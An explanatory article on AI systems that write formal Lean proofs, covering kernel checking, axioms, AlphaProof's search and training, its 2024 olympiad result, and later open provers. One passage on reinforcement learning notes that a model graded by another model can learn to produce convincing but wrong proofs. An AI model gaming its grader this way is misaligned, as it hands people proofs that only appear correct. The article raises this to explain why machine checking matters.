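# AI theorem provers that write formal proofs, from AlphaProof onward: how they work, how their proofs are checked, and what an unreadable proof adds to mathematics

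## What a Lean proof is and what checking it shows

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in it as code, and a computer checks every step. AI theorem provers write such proofs themselves. In July 2024 (a date taken from the timeline in *About*, by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

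Nobody can have read 17 million lines in a day, so the proof's certification depends on what computers checked. Mathematicians now disagree about how much they gain from a theorem proved in this form, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing exactly what the computers did.

The idea of machine-checked proof is much older than Lean. In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics. Later proof assistants such as Mizar, Isabelle and Coq let people write proofs for a machine to check, but this took a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*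 (2026). Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and its current version, Lean 4, was officially released in September 2023. Language models were already writing formal proofs by then. An early one, GPT-f, wrote proofs for a checker called Metamath, and 23 of them were added to Metamath's main library as shorter proofs of theorems it already contained.

### One theorem, written twice

An informal proof is written in ordinary prose. For example, an informal proof that if two claims p and q both hold, then q and p both hold, might read: "Suppose p and q. Then q holds, and p holds as well, so we have q and p." The reader has to know what "and" means and why a joint claim can be taken apart and put back together in another order. All informal proofs leave work of this kind to the reader. It takes no time in this example, but in a research paper it can take an expert days.

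A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. In Lean the same theorem looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact And.right h
  exact And.left h
```

The first line is the statement. `Prop` is Lean's name for propositions, `∧` means "and", `h` is a label for the assumption that p and q hold, and the claim to prove stands after the last colon. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. Before any tactic has run, the proof state is:

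```
p q : Prop
h : p ∧ q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The proof can use everything above the last line, and the goal follows the `⊢` sign. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of q and a proof of p together make a proof of `q ∧ p`. It replaces the one goal with two, `⊢ q` and `⊢ p`. Then `exact And.right h` closes the first with the right-hand half of the assumption, and `exact And.left h` closes the second with the left-hand half, leaving no goals. A person working in an editor sees the proof state change after each line, and many AI provers take the same text as input and propose a tactic.

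Strictly, the three tactics are not the proof. They are instructions for building one, as Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a chapter of the standard textbook, explains. What they build is a proof term:

```
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

One could type this term directly and skip the tactics, which is easier for so small a theorem. Tactics become useful when a proof has more steps. The *Introduction* to another textbook, *Mathematics in Lean*, proves that m times n is even whenever n is even, say n = 2k. The tactic `use m * k` supplies the number whose double should equal m times n, `rw` replaces n with 2k in the goal, and `ring` proves the remaining equation, m(2k) = 2(mk). Hardly anyone would spell out that equation on paper, but Lean needs a proof of it, which `ring` builds from the laws of arithmetic. The person who typed `ring` never needs to look at the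 result, so even proofs that people write by hand contain a layer that people seldom read.

### Statements as types, proofs as objects

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 3 has the type "natural number", a word has the type "string", and a compiler will reject a program that divides a word by a number. Lean extends types to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The line `h : p ∧ q` can therefore be read as "h is an object of type p ∧ q" or "h is a proof of p and q", which mean the same thing in Lean.

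In this scheme, a proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The term for `swap` is such a function, which takes a pair and returns its two proofs in the opposite order. Logicians call this way of matching statements with types the Curry–Howard correspondence. The *Propositions and Proofs* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4 allows readers who find it too metaphysical to treat it as a coding trick, in which a true statement gets a type with one object and a false statement gets an empty type. Exhibiting an object of the type then shows that the statement is true.

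Lean then checks a proof by checking its type. This is done by the kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, describes the procedure. For each theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the type the author declared. In `swap`, `h` has type `p ∧ q`, so `And.right h` has type `q` and `And.left h` has type `p`. `And.intro` joins them in that order into a term of type `q ∧ p`. This matches the declared type, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the two halves were in their original order, the kernel would compute `p ∧ q`, which doesn't match the declared type, and reject the term.

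Only the kernel's work counts towards the verdict. A tactic may have a bug, and a language model may propose nonsense, but neither can do worse than produce a term that a correct kernel turns down. Specialists call this design the de Bruijn criterion: however elaborate the search for a proof, it must end in a term that a small checker can judge alone. (Kernels have had bugs too, which is why people also run independently written checkers over important proofs.)

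Lean's kernel also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Later proofs can use a theorem but cannot depend on how it was proved, which is convenient for a library. If anyone found a ten-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would be interchangeable with the 17-million-line proof inside Lean, and it would be better only in ways that matter to people.

### Axioms, "sorry" and Mathlib

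Lean proofs start from the rules of Lean's basic logic, which cover functions, pairs, numbers and the like. They can also use three axioms that the standard library adds. The *Axioms and Computation* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains each one.

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can stand in for the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` serves the common habit of lumping objects together, for instance all whole numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7. It guarantees that the lumped objects really do become equal.
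- `Classical.choice` supplies an object of any type that has at least one, without any indication of which.

These three imply the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. Most mathematicians rely on all of this daily without mentioning it.

Anyone can declare further axioms, and a proof that relies on a false one can't be trusted. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives a two-line example in which a false axiom yields a "proof" that 2 = 5. Users can spot such axioms because Lean tracks every axiom a theorem uses, including those it inherits from earlier theorems, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran that command on the five main theorems of Alpöge's library, and it listed only the three standard axioms.

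The same command catches unfinished work. A writer who cannot yet prove something can put the word `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean issues a warning and carries on as if the proof were there, so people can lay out a long argument first and fill in the parts later. This is also a natural way to set a problem for a machine. A file holds the statement followed by `sorry`, and the solver has to replace that word with a proof. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything, and the command lists this axiom for every theorem that depends on it. The editor's tick marks appear beside a theorem even when it depends on an earlier one that ends in `sorry`.

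Hardly anyone starts from the bare axioms. Lean's users share a library, Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017 from parts of Lean's own core library. According to Hales's figures from October 2026, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. It covers algebra, analysis, geometry, number theory, probability and other fields, and a proof can cite any theorem in it. The definitions matter at least as much as the theorems for judging AI proofs. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted. Alpöge's library had to contain a proof of that statement rather than a substitute.

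### What acceptance establishes

If Lean's kernel works correctly, a proof it accepts shows that the formal statement, with the definitions it uses, follows from the proof's axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. To conclude that the statement is true, one must also believe the axioms and the logic. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed that ordinary set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic can each encode the other, given some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who already trusts set theory with those assumptions therefore has little more to accept.

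The kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the formal statement is the intended one. A mistake in a definition can make a hard conjecture trivial, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of the trivial version. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states this limit plainly, and it also advises users to take the same precautions with an unreviewed AI-generated proof as with a deliberate attempt to deceive. Comparing a formal statement with what mathematicians mean by it takes people who understand both. For the Riemann hypothesis, people vetted Mathlib's definition, and software then confirmed that the library proved exactly that statement.

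Acceptance also doesn't show that a result is new or worth having. The kernel has no access to the literature, so searching for earlier proofs remains a separate job, as Jiang and colleagues stress. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers University mathematician who has edited a journal, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Editors ask whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and Lean can help only with the first question.

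A proof can pass Lean's type checker without anyone understanding it. The checker verifies one small step at a time and doesn't use the proof's overall plan, if it has one. A person can therefore learn that the theorem holds without learning why.

A rejection shows only that this term is not a proof of this statement. The statement may still be true and may even have an easy proof.

### Why a checker suits machine learning

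Many modern AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a large number of accurate scores, which are hard to get for informal proofs. Expert graders are slow and expensive. If another model does the grading, the model being trained can learn to write proofs that look convincing but contain errors the grader misses.

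A kernel checks a proof without a human grader, and fluent prose has no effect on the result. Checking is also fast. On the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public benchmark of independent checkers, the fastest one checks all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland recorded that one independent checker accepted the full exported proof in under 28 minutes. Most attempts during training are far smaller. A model that works tactic by tactic also gets feedback from the proof state after each one, showing whether the command ran and what remains to prove. Sebastian Ullrich, who founded the Lean FRO with de Moura, sees the same benefit for students, who otherwise wait about a week for a marked exercise sheet.

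Lean's verdict on a proof has two weaknesses as a training signal. It is all or nothing, so a model that cannot yet prove any of the theorems it is given gets only rejections and has little to learn from. It also gives a short, illuminating proof the same score as a sprawling one, so the training does not favor readable proofs unless the designers add another reward.

### Two kinds of opacity

One thing people may mean when they call an AI proof "opaque" is that the model is opaque. A large neural network uses billions of numerical parameters to propose a tactic, and nobody can explain in detail why it proposed that one. This does not matter for the correctness of the theorem, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of where it came from. Mathematicians have similarly always checked each other's proofs without requiring an explanation of where the ideas came from.

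The other is the proof. A formal proof records every inference for anyone to inspect, but it can still be opaque in the sense that no person has followed it as an argument. Alpöge's library consists of 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and might still not understand the idea of the proof.

A model that nobody understands can produce a three-line proof that any student can follow, and a conventional program whose every instruction is understood can generate a case-check too long for anyone to read, as happened with the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. Researchers might therefore learn exactly how a network picks its tactics and still have 17 million lines of proof that nobody understands. A mathematician who finds the argument in those lines can explain it to colleagues without knowing anything about the network.

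## How AlphaProof finds a proof

The three tactics that prove `swap` are easy to find because each proof state leaves only one sensible move. An olympiad problem can need many more steps, and at each one a prover can try any tactic with any arguments. Almost all of these fail or bring the proof no closer. AlphaProof pairs a language model, which proposes tactics, with a search that explores the resulting proof states in Lean. Its designers took the approach from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) described the method in Nature more than a year after the olympiad result that made the system known.

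Unlike a chess player, AlphaProof has no opponent to practise against, so its designers had to supply it with problems. It also never has to commit to a move. A prover can go back to any earlier proof state, so AlphaProof runs a single long search for each theorem, as Kripner and Straka point out in *NanoProof* (2026). Their own prover follows AlphaProof's design at a much smaller scale. Google DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's code nor its training data, so outsiders have had to study the parts of the design in rebuilds like this one.

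### The network

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model of its time. Its encoder reads the proof state, and its decoder writes candidate tactics, six at a time.

The network also estimates how many tactics remain in the proof. This estimate, called the value, is negative so that higher is better. A state with value −3 should be three tactics from the end. The network picks the value from 64 bins, much as it would pick a word.

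Training began with 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The network then learned from about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics taken from Mathlib. This second stage took only 500 training steps, compared with 3 million for the first. Kripner and Straka explain that a prover of this kind needs this initial training because it is hard to write tactics that are both valid and varied, and a search can't work without them.

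### Eighty million statements to practise on

Reinforcement learning needs many problems, and people have written few in formal languages. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate problem statements from ordinary prose into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the model translated about one million informal problems. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AlphaProof-style prover for security protocols, gives the number of resulting formal statements as about 80 million, or roughly 80 per problem. The translator supplied only the statements, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs.

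Some of these translations are bound to be wrong, but this does little harm in training. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can practise on a mistranslated statement whether it is true or false. A disproof is a proof of the opposite statement, and the kernel checks it in the same way. In the main training phase, the designers set half of the attempts to be disproofs. A wrong translation is a serious problem only when somebody wants the answer to the original question.

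The translation took 100,000 TPU-days, according to Kripner and Straka (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day). The main phase of reinforcement learning took 80,000.

In that phase, the network learns little from problems that it always fails or always solves. A component called the matchmaker therefore weights the problems it draws, so that most of the practice falls on those at the edge of what the network can do. After eight attempts at a problem, the matchmaker starts to adjust the weight based on AlphaProof's record. A problem that AlphaProof sometimes solves keeps a weight of 1. One that it has neither proved nor disproved drops to 0.1, one that it has proved twelve times in a row drops to 0.001, and one that it has disproved is no longer drawn.

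The matchmaker also sets how long each search runs. A new problem gets 250 simulations, each of which is one pass through the search described below. Each failure multiplies this number by 1.17, up to a cap of 16,000, which a problem reaches after about 27 failures.

When a search succeeds, the system stores the proof as pairs of states and tactics, of which it keeps up to 60 million. The network trains on this store, with 10% of human-written Mathlib examples mixed in. Training reinforces the successful tactics and adjusts the value estimates to match the number of tactics the proof needed. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which can solve somewhat harder problems.

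### Choosing the next tactic

The search builds a tree whose root is the theorem. Each branch is a tactic and leads to the proof state that Lean returns. A simulation starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring tactic at each state until it reaches a state that the network has not yet evaluated. The network then proposes six tactics and estimates that state's value. Lean runs the tactics at once, and the search discards those that produce errors. The search then uses the new value to update the estimate for every state along the path.

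Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built another open prover on AlphaProof's design and printed the rule for the scores. With β, the symbol in AlphaProof's supplement, the score of tactic a in state s is:

```
score(s, a) = β^(−V(s,a) − 1)  +  c(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))
```

The first term measures how promising the tactic looks. V(s,a) is the value of the state that the tactic leads to, minus one for the tactic itself. A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1, which makes the term equal to 1. AlphaProof's β is 0.99, so a tactic that leaves ten more steps gets 0.90, and one that leaves fifty gets 0.61. AlphaZero uses the value directly, which works because a game's result lies between a loss and a win. A proof can be any length, and Cosler and colleagues explain that the power of β keeps the first term on the same scale as the second.

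The second term is a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken tactic a from that state. P(s,a) is the weight the network gives the tactic. The factor c(s) grows slowly with N(s). In AlphaProof's settings, it is 0.001 + log((N(s) + 3201) / 3200).

Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times and can choose between two tactics that the network rates equally, so that P is 0.5 for both. The first appears to be ten steps from the end of the proof and has been tried 98 times. The second appears to be twenty steps from the end and has been tried once. Their scores are 0.906 and 0.898, so the search picks the first again. Each further visit to the state raises the second tactic's bonus, and at 107 visits its score overtakes the first's and the search tries it again. If that try uncovers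 a shorter route, the second tactic's value rises and the search switches to it. Otherwise, the search soon returns to the first.

AlphaProof evens out the network's preferences with a "temperature" of 200 before using them in this formula, which reduces their influence. If the temperature works as it does in Wang and colleagues' prover, a tactic that the network rates a thousand times less likely than another still gets 97% as much weight. The network steers the search mainly through the six tactics it proposes.

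The search can still try a tactic outside those six later, because it sometimes requests more from the network. It does so when the number of earlier requests at a state is at most C × N(s)^0.6, where N(s) is the number of visits to that state. AlphaProof's C is 0.01, so a state gets its second batch only after about 2,150 visits. Few states except those near the root receive that many.

In Wang and colleagues' prover, which is about half the size of AlphaProof, the value estimate added little to the number of theorems proved. When they set every estimate to zero, the prover still solved 193 of 244 competition problems, compared with 195 before. On the 193 problems that both versions solved, the average proof grew from 16.5 tactics to 17.4. AlphaProof works on harder problems, where good estimates might matter more.

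### When one goal becomes two

Many tactics split a goal. Kripner and Straka use the theorem that n is smaller than 2n whenever n is a natural number above zero. After the first tactic has moved the assumption into place, the proof state is:

```
n : ℕ
h : n > 0
⊢ n < 2 * n
```

Every natural number is either zero or one more than another natural number. The tactic `cases n` uses this fact to replace the goal with two:

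```
h : 0 > 0
⊢ 0 < 2 * 0

h : n' + 1 > 0
⊢ n' + 1 < 2 * (n' + 1)
```

A proof of the theorem must close both cases. The first assumes that zero is greater than zero, which is impossible, so one tactic closes it, but the second needs a real argument.

The search tree therefore has two kinds of node. At an OR node, the search chooses among tactics and needs only one that works. At an AND node, such as the one `cases n` creates, every part needs a proof. Suppose the network estimates −1 for the first case and −5 for the second. The AND node takes the lower value, −5. Using `cases n` adds one more tactic, so this route has V = −6 from the original goal, and the first term of its score is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 0.95.

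Adding the parts would have given −7. The difference is small here, but it affects the kind of proof that training favors. AlphaProof's reward is the negative of the proof's depth, which is the number of tactics on its longest branch. A proof that splits into ten easy cases is no deeper than one that splits into two cases of the same difficulty. Training therefore rewards the system for dividing problems into independent parts and does not penalize the total length of the proof.

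At an AND node, AlphaProof works on the hardest part first, because time spent on an easy part is wasted if the hard part has no proof. To do this, it reverses the first term of the score to 1 − β^(−V − 1), which gives 0 for the easy case above and 0.04 for the hard one, and it gives all the parts equal preferences. Cosler and colleagues deliberately left this feature out of their prover. They wanted it to learn from finished parts of proofs during the search, and starting with the hardest part delays finishing any part.

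Some goals cannot be proved separately. To prove 2 ≤ 5 using an intermediate number m, a prover has to show 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 for an m it has not chosen yet. Choosing m = 7 makes the first goal true but the second false. Kripner and Straka's prover keeps such goals together in one node until a proof step fixes m.

Lean still has to check a finished tree as a complete proof, because an invalid proof can get through the search. Kripner and Straka's prover produced 12 invalid proofs, which an older version of the interface to Lean had accepted because it ran the tactics without calling the kernel.

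### Training again on a single problem

AlphaProof can't solve some problems however long it searches, because its network never proposes a tactic the proof needs. For these it uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it trains further on a single problem. It first generates many variants of the problem. If the problem is a statement about all positive integers n, a variant might fix n or add an assumption. AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove the variants with its usual search, trains on those it solves, and returns to the original problem with the updated network. It repeats this cycle until it finds a proof or uses up its allotted computation.

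The network cannot learn from the original problem while it remains unsolved, but some of the variants are easier, and their proofs use tactics that work on problems similar to the original. A variant doesn't have to be useful or even true, because only the original theorem counts in the end. Hubert and colleagues gave each variant 125 simulations at first and doubled the number after every failure. A quarter of the training examples came from Mathlib and the main training phase.

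The supplement includes solve rates on two collections of problems in Lean, one from past International Mathematical Olympiads and one from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The budgets are per problem. The first two columns of figures show results when AlphaProof only searched, and the last two show results when it also trained on variants.

| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
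|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
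| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

These 2025 results were strong for their time, but they took a lot of computing. Increasing the budget a thousandfold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on olympiad algebra and by 27 on Putnam number theory. Putnam geometry was an exception, with a higher rate at 12 TPU-hours than at either of the larger budgets.

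The supplement has no figures for plain search at 50 TPU-days, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from training on variants and how much from extra computing. Plain search seems to level off in some subjects. In Putnam linear algebra, 360 times more search added 0.2 points, and the first budget with training on variants then added 11. Wang and colleagues saw similar flattening in their prover, where 16 times more simulations raised the number of solved problems from 188 to 195. In olympiad number theory, however, search alone brought the larger gain.

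AlphaProof was clearly weakest in combinatorics, where it solved about one in five problems even with 500 TPU-days for each. The paper's claims cover only competition mathematics. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025), the authors acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem and leave these to future work. Google DeepMind later applied a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, to research problems.

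### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. In its announcement, Google DeepMind credits nine Lean experts on the project but doesn't say who translated the problems.

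AlphaProof solved three problems:

- Problem 1, in algebra, asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum of the whole-number parts of α, 2α and so on up to nα is a multiple of n. The answer is the even integers.
- Problem 2, in number theory, asks for all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. Only (1, 1) works.
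- Problem 6, in algebra, concerns functions on the rational numbers that satisfy an unusual either-or equation. It asks how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take, and the answer is at most two. Only five contestants solved this problem, the hardest of the year.

All three problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Lean can only check a statement that already contains the answer. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could run Python code, generate hundreds of candidate answers for each problem, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then disproved wrong candidates and proved the right one. This account comes from the AlphaProof paper, as quoted by a reader in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread that a coauthor opened on the Lean users' forum.

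AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, Problem 4, 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, as expected from AlphaProof's benchmark results. The four solutions all received full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, at the top of the silver-medal range. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

The AI systems scored at the level of a silver medallist but worked under different conditions. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The AI systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others, and AlphaProof was training on variants of the contest problems during that time. Contestants also have to read the problems themselves and find their own answers.

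Two mathematicians scored the solutions under the olympiad's rules: Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the committee that selected the problems. Gowers was very impressed that the program could find a non-obvious construction, which he called "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Lemmata's newsletter article *AlphaProof and the IMO* was less enthusiastic, judging that anything people would consider creative was still out of reach. It also suggested that the formal checker might make AlphaProof easier to scale up than other systems, and noted that people had come to see brilliance in the moves of game-playing programs trained in a similar way.

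### Reading an AlphaProof proof

The score doesn't measure whether a solution is creative, so one has to look at the proofs. The supplement contains six, from the olympiad and the Putnam competition. The shortest, for Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad, has only two tactics. The problem gives four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1. AlphaProof's first tactic introduces a standard inequality between weighted averages, which implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². A trained contestant would recognise this step at once. The second tactic, `nlinarith`, multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that yields the goal. AlphaProof supplied some hints, including the cubes of a − b, b − c and c − d. Lean finds a combination that works, which proves the remaining inequality but doesn't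 show the reader why it holds.

The other five proofs are longer and much harder on the eye. One of them shows that a certain kind of smooth map of the plane never sends two points to the same place. It opens with this line:

```
refine'λa B b=>by_contra (λ (x :) => _)
```

The proof starts with two points, `a` and `B`, that the map sends to the same place, and assumes they are different in order to derive a contradiction. The lowercase `b` names the assumption that the map sends them to the same place, and `x` names the assumption that they differ. Mathematicians would not normally choose these names. In several of the other proofs, an assumption is named `and`.

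A patient reader can sometimes recover the idea behind one of AlphaProof's proofs. A 2002 Putnam problem was to prove that, among any five points on a sphere, some four lie in one closed hemisphere. The usual solution takes a few lines. The great circle through two of the points divides the sphere into two hemispheres that both include the circle. At least two of the other three points lie in the same hemisphere, and together with the first two they make four. AlphaProof's proof contains the same argument in a form that is harder to recognize. It builds a matrix from two of the points and a row of zeros, and uses the fact that the determinant is zero to obtain a direction perpendicular to both points. Then it goes through the possible signs for the remaining three points. It also proves that a matrix of zeros has determinant zero, a fact it does not seem to use later.

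AlphaProof also takes stranger steps. In a proof about an integral, it considers two cases, one where real numbers exist and one where they don't, and closes the second with a single tactic. The step is valid, so the kernel accepts it. Kripner and Straka's prover, which also learned by search, produced similarly unnecessary steps. They wrote a program to remove redundant tactics, which shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic, including one that went from 30 tactics to 3.

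The reward may explain why the lines are so dense. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of their prover, from before, during and after reinforcement learning, on 151 problems that all three could solve. The average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66. Their prover, like AlphaProof, receives a penalty for each tactic, whatever the tactic contains, so it can reduce the total penalty by packing several operations into one tactic. Google DeepMind's first release of the olympiad proofs, in 2024, included comments that people had added. The versions in the paper omit these to save space, as Wieser mentions in the forum thread.

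In the same thread, Timothy Chow reported that a current version of Lean rejected the proof about the map of the plane. Another user, Alex Meiburg, explained that `field_simp`, a tactic in the proof, had changed substantially since AlphaProof used it. The theorem was never in doubt, and the proof still works in the version of Lean for which AlphaProof wrote it. Library maintainers often have to repair proofs whose tactics stop working when the library changes, and to do so they must work out what the broken line was meant to do.

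## Open prover models and the olympiad systems that followed

AlphaProof gets a new proof state from Lean after every tactic. Most provers released in 2025 instead write a complete proof as one piece of text before submitting it to Lean.

Kripner and Straka explain that a whole-proof model never receives a proof state, so it has to work out what remains to prove after each of its own tactics. If it gets this wrong on line 5, the next fifty lines are probably useless. But developers can start from an ordinary language model and change little, whereas a search-based prover needs specially prepared training data, a close connection to Lean and a search program. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also argues in *Seed-Prover* (2025) that writing one line at a time is too fine-grained for high-level reasoning.

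Neither design has clearly won. The American company Harmonic built a search-based prover called Aristotle. Its paper, *Aristotle* (2025), says the benchmark lead had alternated between the two designs for two years.

Three whole-proof models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, have public weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Lin, Tang and colleagues also released the code and data for Goedel-Prover-V2. Their paper, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), lists ByteDance's Seed-Prover as closed. Harmonic offers Aristotle as an online service.

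### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

Mathematicians usually reach a hard theorem through a series of smaller claims. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, automated this with two models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, first works out a proof in prose and then writes an outline of it in Lean. For the theorem that two real numbers with sum 2 have a product of at most 1, the outline might be:

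```
theorem product_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 4 * (a * b) = (a + b) ^ 2 - (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h3 : a * b ≤ 1 := by sorry
  exact h3
```

Each `have` introduces an intermediate claim. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, then tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof. It may assume the earlier claims, so it can prove `h3` from `h1` and `h2` even if those are still unproved. Once it has replaced every `sorry`, the pieces form a complete proof.

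The team mainly used this procedure to make training data. They chose problems that the 7B model could not prove in one go but could prove in pieces, and joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's prose reasoning. They began training the final model on a few hundred of these examples. This model has 671 billion parameters and writes both the reasoning and the proof. At first its proofs often departed from its outline, so the team penalized any proof that left out a planned step. This raised accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

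### Reasoning first, then learning from Lean's verdict

Kimina-Prover, released in the same month, April 2025, also reasons at length before it writes Lean. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers made their examples in the opposite direction, starting with finished formal proofs and having a general-purpose model reconstruct reasoning that could have led to them.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can run with or without the written reasoning, so the two modes can be compared. On miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-competition problems, the 671B model solved 82.4% within 32 attempts when it reasoned first and 73.8% when it did not. Reasoning made the average output about nine times longer, but without it the model reached only 78.3% even after 8,192 attempts, which produced roughly 29 times as much text as the 32 attempts with reasoning.

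After the initial examples, DeepSeek's team trained the model by reinforcement learning, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem. Each gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and the method then compares each reward with the rest of the group. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give the rule:

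```
advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)
```

Here r(i) is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes every token of the two accepted proofs more likely and every token of the six rejected ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A cap limits the size of each update. The group average serves as the baseline, as the value estimate does in AlphaProof, so this method needs no value network.

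Rare successes get more weight. In the groups of 32 that DeepSeek's team used, a single success has an advantage of about +5.57. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore filter problems by how often the model solves them. Lin and colleagues kept those that their model solved at least once but at most 75% of the time, and ByteDance dropped any that Seed-Prover solved more than a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also removed the normalization, which can bias training with respect to length. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

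The rule treats a proof as a whole, so if nineteen tactics are sound and the twentieth fails, training discourages all twenty. Kim and Yun used Lean's error report, which shows where the first failure occurred, to score the tactics before that point differently from those after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this extra training raised one 7B prover's score on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%. Its score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, barely changed (19.1% before, 19.0% after).

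### Correcting a proof from error messages

Goedel-Prover-V2, which a team led from Princeton released in the summer of 2025, learned to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages, as people who write long Lean proofs usually have to. After a failed attempt, the model receives its earlier proof and reasoning together with Lean's messages, and writes a new version. By default, it can revise a proof twice.

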